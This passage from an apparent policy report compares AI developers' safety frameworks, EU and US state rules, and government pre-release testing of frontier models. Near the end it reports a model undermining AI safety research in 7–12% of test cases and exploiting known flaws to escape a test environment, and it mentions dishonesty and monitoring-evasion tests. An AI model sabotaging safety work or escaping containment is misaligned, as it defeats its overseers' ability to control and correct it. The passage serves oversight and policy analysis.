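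These limits are easy to apply. In the model card for Grok 4, from the same month, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK, so the model passed. But a pass doesn't show that people could keep control of Grok, because MASK wouldn't detect whether a model that is honest in conversation could disable the software that monitors it. Meta uses MASK as one sign of a model's tendencies, alongside tests of whether the model can evade monitoring.

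xAI's limit also appears slightly stricter than Meta's. A model that lied in 55% of cases would fail at xAI but pass at Meta, if both companies score the test in the same way. No government assessment could show which limit is right, since neither company has established how a score on MASK relates to the chance of losing control.

xAI tests its models' weapons-related knowledge with benchmarks that Meta also uses, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the virology test. The center also led the work on WMDP and MASK with Scale AI, a data company. xAI therefore relies partly on tests from an organisation whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised it on safety.

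Both weapons benchmarks draw partly on official material. Experts wrote the virology questions from laboratory experience, but SecureBio later marked 63 of the 101 text-only questions as ones a model should refuse. According to Meta, the marking policy covers acquiring, producing and spreading select agents, as well as getting around equipment controls. A company that adopts these labels is therefore using the federal list of select agents, even if unknowingly.

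The 2024 paper on the WMDP benchmark opens with President Biden's executive order on AI, which warned that language models could help people develop weapons. The citation is brief, but it suggests that official concern was one reason for the project. The researchers also removed sensitive and export-controlled information before publishing the questions. Government rules therefore kept some material out of the benchmark, so it can't measure how well a model knows the information that officials most want to restrict.

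WMDP has also lost much of its value as a measure. Meta reports that Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 88% and 90% on WMDP's biology questions, while experts scored about 60% on a subset. A developer that set a threshold on this score would learn very little about which of the three models was most dangerous.

### Which kind of threshold leaves more room for government evidence

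Thresholds stated as outcomes give developers more room to use government risk assessments than thresholds stated as test scores. Suppose a police agency reported that fraud gangs are held back mainly by the difficulty of laundering money. Meta already includes the movement of funds in its scam scenario, so it could give that ability more weight, design a test for it, and rate a model as high-risk based on the result. xAI would have to add a new test and a new limit to do the same, because the report would not change a model's MASK score or its count of refusals.

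This openness makes Meta's decisions harder to check. Meta has to judge whether a model "substantially contributes" to a scenario, and it could change that judgement after a government briefing, or ignore the briefing, without any visible difference in the framework. An outsider who can run MASK can check whether a model passes xAI's limit. For xAI, government evidence has to be considered earlier, when someone writes the test questions or decides which queries to restrict.

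Meta's BioTIER limit combines the two approaches by linking a catastrophic outcome to a score. The questions draw on a government source, which therefore affects what the model must refuse. A government assessment could help most with the next step, deciding whether a score of 80% is enough. That depends on how many people are likely to ask for help the model must refuse, and what they could do with the answers they get.

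## Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Mistral, Chinese and other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, they are Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. Unlike the current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, NVIDIA's cites government risk assessments. But METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, or in Cohere's and Naver's, so NVIDIA has none that an assessment could help to set.

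Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, revises a document from February 2025. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, but the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison already included it. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's approach, which applies from August 2025. Cohere published version 1.0 of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025. The table lists the official sources cited in these four documents.

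| Developer and date | Government source | Risk | Operative or passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | EU, California and New York rules | All tracked risks | Operative: they decide which models Microsoft screens |
| Microsoft | Two NIST security publications; joint guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Theft of models | Passing |
| Microsoft | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | None in particular | Passing |
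| Microsoft and Amazon | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | All tracked risks | Passing |
| Amazon, by March 2025 | FIPS 140, a US standard for encryption equipment | Theft of data | Passing: describes an existing certification |
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | UK discussion paper on frontier AI (2023) | Frontier models in general | Passing, twice |
| NVIDIA | UK Government Office for Science, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination | Passing: used to confirm a list |
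| NVIDIA | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Hazards of ordinary products | Passing |
| Cohere, February 2025 | No document; NIST named as an outside tester | None in particular | Passing |

### NVIDIA's British sources

NVIDIA writes that it isn't developing frontier models, so its framework mostly concerns narrower products, such as software that recognises objects. Staff score each model from one to five on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores is the model's overall score. A frontier model would score five, and an independent body such as NVIDIA's ethics committee would have to approve a detailed risk assessment.

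Three footnotes cite British government papers from October 2023, and two of them cite the same discussion paper under slightly different titles. One of those two footnotes is close to a threshold. Simkin and colleagues cite the paper when they write that frontier models are hard to assess because people can use them in so many unforeseen situations. In the next sentence, they reserve the top score for models with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" or a high degree of autonomy. The paper supports the general concern, but the score follows from NVIDIA's own definition of a frontier model, and a reader could understand the score without the footnote.

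NVIDIA lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. It cites OpenAI in the footnote to this list. NVIDIA says it identified the hazards with its own method and "confirmed" them by reviewing existing literature, citing a paper from the Government Office for Science. It therefore compared its list with an official one, which is more than most developers report doing, but by its own account it had already drawn up the list. NVIDIA does not explain why it leaves out loss of control, one of the three main subjects of the British discussion paper.

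NVIDIA cites the discussion paper again to support the claim that companies must keep updating their risk frameworks. By August 2025 the paper was 22 months old, and the first full International AI Safety Report had been out since January.

NVIDIA could have made better use of an official assessment in its scoring of individual hazards, where it multiplies three numbers:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

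The total score is the product of likelihood, severity and observability, which each run from 1 to 4, so it ranges from 1 to 64. Severity is the sum of two scores, for how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. Observability also combines two, for how hard the hazard is to detect and to predict. Each of these four scores runs from 0.5 to 2. A hazard with 3 for both severity and observability has a total of 9 if its likelihood is very low and 36 if it is high.

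Likelihood can therefore quadruple the risk score. Bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre publish formal judgements on likelihood, but NVIDIA cites nobody on the subject. In its worked example, the disinformation risk score falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add an invisible watermark. The 49 is presumably illustrative, since the formula can produce 48 but not 49.

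NVIDIA also keeps a repository of hazards, partly drawn from the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor records incidents but doesn't estimate how likely a danger is. NVIDIA says the repository suits models with a known use, and that for frontier models the company has to consider risks that are still speculative.

### How laws shape Microsoft's testing

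Microsoft tests its models in two stages. It first uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, to find models that need a closer look, then tests those models for specific dangerous capabilities. Microsoft applies the first stage to any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and names the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. This citation is operative because readers need the laws to know which models Microsoft has to screen.

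Microsoft also screens a model after fine-tuning (further training) that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it doesn't know how much was used to train another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. Both thresholds match the European Commission's guidelines on modified models, but Microsoft doesn't cite them.

The laws also affected the list of risks. In 2025 Microsoft tracked CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry report that Microsoft cites, describes an emerging consensus on much the same three. Microsoft can't have taken its list from that report, which came out four months after the first version of Microsoft's framework. In the 2026 change log, Microsoft writes that it updated the framework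 after the EU code of practice and the two state laws were final, and the first change it lists is adding harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The rules gave Microsoft a reason to name two new risks, manipulation and loss of control, but it has set no thresholds for either and says it is still "researching approaches" to testing for them. It doesn't cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out the same month, on either subject.

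The older thresholds have no official source either. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level for CBRN weapons if, for example, it gives an expert meaningful help in developing a "highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI uses nearly the same words but makes their meaning definite by including a comparison with a CDC category, which Microsoft omits.

Microsoft builds a risk model for each danger, covering likely attackers, technical bottlenecks, and the probability and severity of each scenario. It says outside experts informed these models but doesn't name them. Some may be government officials, since SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft has worked on AI evaluation with CAISI and with institutes in Australia, Singapore and the UK.

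For security, Microsoft lists the same three official publications that Anthropic cited in 2025 and, like Anthropic, doesn't match them to particular controls. Microsoft uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework more than OpenAI does, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* organises the company's work under the framework's four functions. But Microsoft uses these functions to manage AI generally, and none of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities depends on them.

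### Amazon and Cohere

Amazon says its framework is consistent with the Seoul commitments and links to the British government's copy of them. It cites no official source for its three thresholds, which cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It promises to work with governments, experts and other companies to keep the thresholds up to date, but names no agency or finding.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, reports tests of that model for the same three dangers. Neither the paper nor the framework explains why Amazon chose them. Amazon also refers to its framework in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in answer to a question about how it classifies risks.

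Amazon's most exact reference to an official source is to FIPS 140, a US government encryption standard. Amazon stores the keys that protect its models' data in a service certified at Level 3 of that standard. But it built the service for its cloud customers in general, and the standard doesn't explain any choice Amazon made about AI risk.

Cohere rejects the approach that most of the others share. It argues that research on catastrophic risks is immature, and that studies of biological risk ignore the later steps of an attack and don't systematically compare language models with the internet. The criticism about internet comparisons was too sweeping even in February 2025, because OpenAI's 2024 study had compared people using GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. The criticism about the later steps of an attack is stronger, because that study and the AI Security Institute's later one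 tested written work.

Cohere concentrates on risks it can observe today, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. To find weaknesses in its systems, it uses lists from OWASP, a non-profit security group, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Neither list is a government assessment. Cohere considers a model ready for release if it does not perform significantly worse than the previous one in its tests. Under that rule, a large improvement in a model's biology skills would not block its release, so official evidence about biological weapons would not affect the decision.

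### Naver, G42 and Magic

Naver's first framework dealt with loss of control and misuse, which it introduced as the harms that "many people voice concern over", without naming a particular source (NAVER, 2024). Lee (2026) reports that *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (NAVER, 2026), dated 7 July, extends the company's safety management from models to services such as a shopping agent. An assessment of severe risks from frontier models would be less useful for that broader task.

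METR quotes the biological thresholds of Magic and G42. A model reaches Magic's threshold if, for instance, a non-expert could use it to make a viable pandemic agent. G42's threshold refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Neither definition, as METR quotes it, cites an official source. When G42 (2025) announced its framework, it affirmed its commitment to the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit. G42 credited two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, for help with the content.

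### Mistral and the Chinese developers

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, the French company Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published the safety framework they call for. Mistral has also signed the EU code of practice, which requires a framework, so it may have written one without publishing it. It came last for safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

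According to METR's list, the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, also had no published framework at the end of 2025, so they had none in which to cite either China's national framework or the International AI Safety Report. DeepSeek was not on the list.

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework separates risks in the technology from risks in how people use it, and recommends technical and organisational measures against both. It covers the risks that AI could help people with weapons and that humans could lose control of AI, but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it is closer to guidance than to a risk assessment.

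The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. METR's list, which covers companies, doesn't include it. It is unclear whether Chinese developers rely on either official document. A passing citation of the national framework would not show that they do, because a company might cite national guidance just to show regulators that it is cooperative.

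### Do smaller developers rely more on official sources?

NVIDIA is the only one of the four companies in the table that cites a government risk assessment, but it derives nothing from the assessment. This only weakly supports the idea that developers outside the largest laboratories rely more on official sources. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon are also hard to describe as small, since they are among the most valuable companies in the world.

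The documents suggest that smaller developers borrow mostly from private organisations, though they might be expected to turn to governments because they have fewer staff to build threat models. G42 had help from METR and SaferAI, and Cohere uses the OWASP and MITRE lists. Even Amazon thanks METR for feedback. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a model document with placeholder sections that any developer may copy, and it draws primarily on the EU code. A company with two people working on safety could adapt it in a few days, whereas it would have to turn an official assessment into thresholds and tests itself. The expectation that developers will borrow from governments fits NVIDIA a little better, because a company that isn't building frontier models has little reason to research their dangers from scratch.

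Having customers in government and regulated industries might also lead a developer to cite official sources, and this seems true for computer security. Amazon mentions its government, healthcare and financial customers in the same section as its encryption standard, and Microsoft keeps a public catalogue of the standards its products meet. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also cited NIST's security controls, so the cloud companies aren't unusual in citing official security sources.

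This explanation does not hold for assessments of danger. If customers were the reason for citing official evidence, Cohere should cite the most, because it sells to banks, hospitals and public bodies, but it cites no government document. Its customers' legal duties are reflected only in its attention to discrimination and data protection. Carahsoft, a reseller to US government agencies, describes Cohere's framework as "specifically designed for public sector deployment". Evidently Carahsoft thinks it can sell the framework to officials even though the framework doesn't refer to their own assessments of AI risk.

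## What EU and US state rules require developers to consult

Developers seldom cite government risk assessments by choice, so it matters whether the law requires it. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to doing so, because developers that follow it must consider relevant information from certain official bodies. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to explain how they incorporate standards, which is different from consulting a risk assessment.

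### How developers identify risks under the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (10 July 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the EU market. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

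Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory has to identify its systemic risks:

1. It lists risks that could come from the model, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. While making the list, it takes into account general research and data, information about this model and similar ones, and relevant information from certain official bodies.
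3. It analyses the nature of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could spread, and its sources, such as a model's ability to evade oversight.
4. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic risks stemming from this model.
5. It adds four risks whatever the analysis shows: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
6. It writes scenarios for how each identified risk could come about.

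The four compulsory risks are an official choice that the drafters made after considering "international approaches", but the code contains no estimate of how likely or severe any of them is. A developer that cites the code for its list of risks is therefore citing a rule rather than a risk assessment.

### The clause on official information

The official bodies in the second step are the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and "other initiatives" that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI for the Commission. The panel advises the AI Office and is separate from the United Nations panel with a similar name. The code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of an initiative that the AI Office could endorse. It is unclear whether the AI Office has endorsed the network or any other initiative.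 Without an endorsement, a paper from the network has no special standing under the clause.

The same is true of the International AI Safety Report, unless the AI Office endorses it or passes it on to developers. The drafters knew of the report, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the working groups that worked on the chapter.

The clause also depends on the AI Office having information to communicate. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that the office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier, which they described as "nobody's job", and asked for a foresight unit to do it. The office may have filled the gap since then. If it hasn't, signatories have little information from the office to consider.

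If the information exists, a developer must "take it into account", which is a weaker requirement than adopting or citing it. The clause applies to the search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, which are on the list anyway. It still has some effect on those four, because the developer must reconsider what it learned during identification when it models each risk, estimates its probability and severity, and decides whether it is acceptable.

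Suppose the AI Office published a finding that most people who try to make a biological weapon fail to produce enough of the agent. A signatory wouldn't need the finding to put biological weapons on its list of risks. It would probably have to consider the finding when estimating the risk, and might respond by adding a test of whether its model helps with production. If it cited the finding as its reason for adding the test, the citation would be operative. It could instead record that it had read the finding and considered its existing tests adequate.

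The code also requires signatories to gather what it calls model-independent information for every systemic risk, meaning data and research that can inform the assessment of several models, and to use it in designing tests. A government risk assessment such as an official forecast of cyberattacks fits this description well. The code suggests methods such as web searches, literature reviews, forecasts and expert panels, but doesn't specify which sources to use. A careful literature review on AI and cyberattacks should find the National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts, though a developer that missed them would not clearly have broken the code.

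OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "external research and data, literature reviews, market analyses" and consultation with experts in its account of risk analysis. This is close to the code's own list of methods, and the framework doesn't identify any research that OpenAI found by using them.

The code does name an outside report on security, RAND's report on securing model weights. Signatories must explain to the AI Office how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, "such as" that report. RAND is a private organisation, so a developer could still answer without mentioning a government.

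### California's duty concerns standards

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, one of which is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

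A standard, like government guidance, doesn't estimate how likely or severe a danger is. A developer can therefore meet this part of the law by explaining how it uses the management standard ISO 42001, even if it has never consulted an official forecast of cyberattacks. Basing every threshold on official assessments doesn't meet the requirement if the developer writes nothing about standards or best practices.

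Even on national and international standards, SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that frameworks "must show alignment" with these standards, but an analysis from the California Legislature supports the weaker reading. According to that analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

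SB 53 refers to risk assessments many times, but these are mostly the developer's own. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. From January 2027, the office must also produce an anonymised annual report on safety incidents. That report could become useful official evidence, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to read it.

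The clause on standards probably explains why OpenAI names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. In the same passage, OpenAI refers to "national and international" standards and "industry best practices", which is close to the statute's wording. In this case, the duty has led OpenAI only to mention the two documents in passing.

SB 53 may discourage more exact citations. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about how it implements the framework. The attorney general can check a promise to test for every obstacle identified in a government report more easily than a statement that a company's approach is "informed by" the report, which commits the company to almost nothing. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, which reduces the incentive to be vague but probably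 doesn't remove it.

### New York and Illinois

According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same language as California's law to describe what a framework must contain, including the part on national standards. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that developers must also send the regulator summaries of their own assessments of internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

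Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the definition of catastrophic risk and the clause on standards match California's almost exactly. The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other two states requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

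| Rules | Start | Duty concerning official sources | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and endorsed bodies | AI Office receives the unredacted framework |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Describe the approach to incorporating standards | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
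| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Same as California | Annual independent audit; same penalties as New York |

The Illinois auditor can read unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor could object to a framework that didn't mention standards at all. But the auditor could not call it a violation for a developer to ignore an official estimate of biological risk, because the law doesn't require developers to consult one.

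Illinois may produce such an estimate. By January 2029, its emergency management agency must begin producing annual reports that include any information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. As in California, developers would not have to consider them.

In all three states, a developer can follow a federal document instead of the state's own rules for reporting safety incidents, if the state has designated that document and its requirements are at least as strict. This option does not affect how the developer chooses its thresholds or tests.

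### Fifty deaths or $1 billion

The clearest mark that state law has left on a developer's document is a pair of numbers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

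- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature gives no source for the figures. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, apparently of the same bill, has a threshold of 100 people instead of 50. In its findings, the legislature mentions the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at the governor's request, as reflecting advances that could pose catastrophic risks, but it doesn't connect the report to either figure. If a developer cited the report this way, we would count it as a passing citation.

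OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires, and defines severe harm to include "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages". This reliance on the law is operative, because only the statute explains why these figures are so far below those in the Preparedness Framework.

But OpenAI left out serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and badly injured 200 would meet California's numerical test but not OpenAI's, unless it also caused more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may not have intended a narrower definition, because it gives the figures as an example of severe harm and says elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

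OpenAI also borrowed wording from the EU code and California's rules. Its descriptions of cyber and CBRN risks repeat the code's nearly word for word. For loss of control, it combines the code's phrase about being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" with California's list of crimes.

This borrowing did not visibly change the point at which OpenAI considers a model dangerous. The bar for severe harm fell steeply, but OpenAI kept its upper tiers for cyber and CBRN capabilities, which it had written more than five months before SB 53 became law. It may have kept them for good reason, because a model that helps a novice make a known chemical weapon could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000, and the same capability threshold might suit both the old and new definitions of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't make this argument, and readers can't tell whether it reconsidered the tiers.

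Anthropic, by contrast, left the statutory definition out of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and addressed SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The law requires a company to publish a compliant framework but allows it to keep another policy with its own definitions.

### What regulators can see and demand

OpenAI's public document for the EU is only a summary of its framework, as the company states. A signatory has to give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

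A comparison of the code with OpenAI's summary suggests what the fuller version should add:

- **Timelines:** A signatory has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. OpenAI's summary contains no such estimate.
- **Tiers for manipulation:** The code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI publishes none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".
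- **Government influence:** A signatory has to describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, "including governments", influences its decisions to develop or release models. OpenAI's summary mentions feedback from governments on which risks to cover, and outside experts' opinions on proposed releases, but doesn't describe how governments influence those decisions.

OpenAI may have given the AI Office all of this, or it may still be working out the tiers for manipulation. Either way, the lack of a government source in the public summary is weak evidence about the full framework. The requirement to describe government influence is especially valuable because it covers private consultation, which is otherwise hard to trace. Signatories must also report, for each model, whether outside input informed the decision to proceed. But the answers go to the AI Office, and the public may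 never see them.

The AI Office can also request records of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" behind a signatory's risk assessment. It could ask which official information the company considered, which findings it rejected, and whether it changed any tests as a result. The company doesn't have to keep this material in one place and can assemble it when the office asks. The clause on official information would not let the office require the company to accept a particular finding or cite it publicly. The AI Act itself lets the Commission demand documents from developers and fine them, whether or not they have signed the code.

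California's attorney general has a weaker basis for enforcement. SB 53 lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The attorney general could argue that a company that only names two standards doesn't "describe how" it approaches incorporating them. That seems a fair reading of the law, but a company could probably satisfy it by adding a short paragraph on what it takes from ISO 42001, without mentioning any government's risk assessment.

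## Government testers in system cards

Several developers that cite no government risk assessments still let government staff test their models, often before release. These tests can influence a company more directly than a published report can, because the findings concern its own product and can arrive while it is still deciding what to do with that product. The developer chooses how much of the testing to describe in its system card.

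### How the testers get access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both rely on voluntary agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

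NIST says developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. When a model with its usual safeguards refuses to attack a computer network, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or was trained to refuse, so they need a version that complies to measure its ability. They test the safeguards by trying to get around them in the version that customers will use. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow for work in classified settings, where testers can ask questions whose answers are secret.

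At first the testers published some results themselves. In late 2024 the British and American institutes issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Meta later copied one of the biology tests the institutes had run that year.

### American testing since May 2026

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

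The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the center to alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

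*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer can therefore say that it takes part in government testing, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, but outsiders have no official document describing the tests or the results that would be cause for concern.

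The center still helps to write tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it under a partnership with the center and tested roughly 30 models on it. The models generally got about half the questions right, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's published findings compare models in general but do not establish whether any particular model is safe to release.

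British access has also become less certain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote on 25 September that AISI would reportedly not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The Indian Express separately reported that a British minister said the UK had access to the latest models, so the gap in access may have been short or partial. Because developers grant access voluntarily, a system card may lack an AISI result only because AISI never had access to the model.

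### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, says the company gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for cyber, loss-of-control, CBRN and manipulation risks, and incorporated the results into its overall risk assessment. The card doesn't name the government organizations. It has separate headings for outside tests of cyber skills, automated research and alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), but none for outside tests of CBRN or manipulation.

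The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account of its cyber tests, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In some tests, called "capture the flag" tasks, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI also built simulated networks ("ranges") to test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI gave the model ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

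Three successes show that the model can do this, but ten attempts are too few to establish how reliably. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Anthropic describes very similar tests in its card without naming the tester.

| | AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | AISI | "External partners" |
| Version tested | Mythos Preview | An early snapshot |
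| Human time for the corporate attack | About 20 hours | Over 10 hours |
| Result on the corporate attack | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed; no count given |
| Expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | 73% | No score given |
| Industrial range | Not completed; the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections | Not completed |
| Escape from a closed test environment | Not covered | Exploited known flaws, found no new ones in a well-configured system |

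The tester in the card is almost certainly AISI, even though the estimates of human time differ. AISI may also have run the outside alignment tests, since the passage about them uses the British spelling "behaviour" in an otherwise American document. The testers placed the model partway through a task where it had already begun to undermine AI safety research. The earlier of two versions continued to undermine the research in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it was disappointed but considered the weakness fairly narrow, and it didn't attribute any change in training to the finding.

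Anthropic credits its own testing, not the government, for its main decision, which was to withhold the model from general release and offer it to partners who maintain important software. In that testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. AISI couldn't have changed Anthropic's cyber threshold because the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't have one, and Anthropic notes that the policy did not require it to restrict the model. The monitoring for cyber misuse uses techniques similar to those in Anthropic's earlier work on classifiers.

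AISI's work was still useful evidence. Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, in every trial, so the benchmark could no longer measure how good the model was. None of the three cyber tests that Anthropic reports running itself covered an attack on a whole network. On the public record, AISI added a kind of measurement that Anthropic lacked, and its results supported a decision that Anthropic explains by citing its own findings.

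Anthropic also used the model's failure on the industrial range to argue that the size of its improvement was "bounded". AISI was more careful, noting that a model stuck in the IT sections hasn't shown whether it can attack industrial equipment. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had exceeded that bound, completing the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate one in 6 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, cut this to 4.7 months in February, and then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

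### OpenAI's biological safeguards

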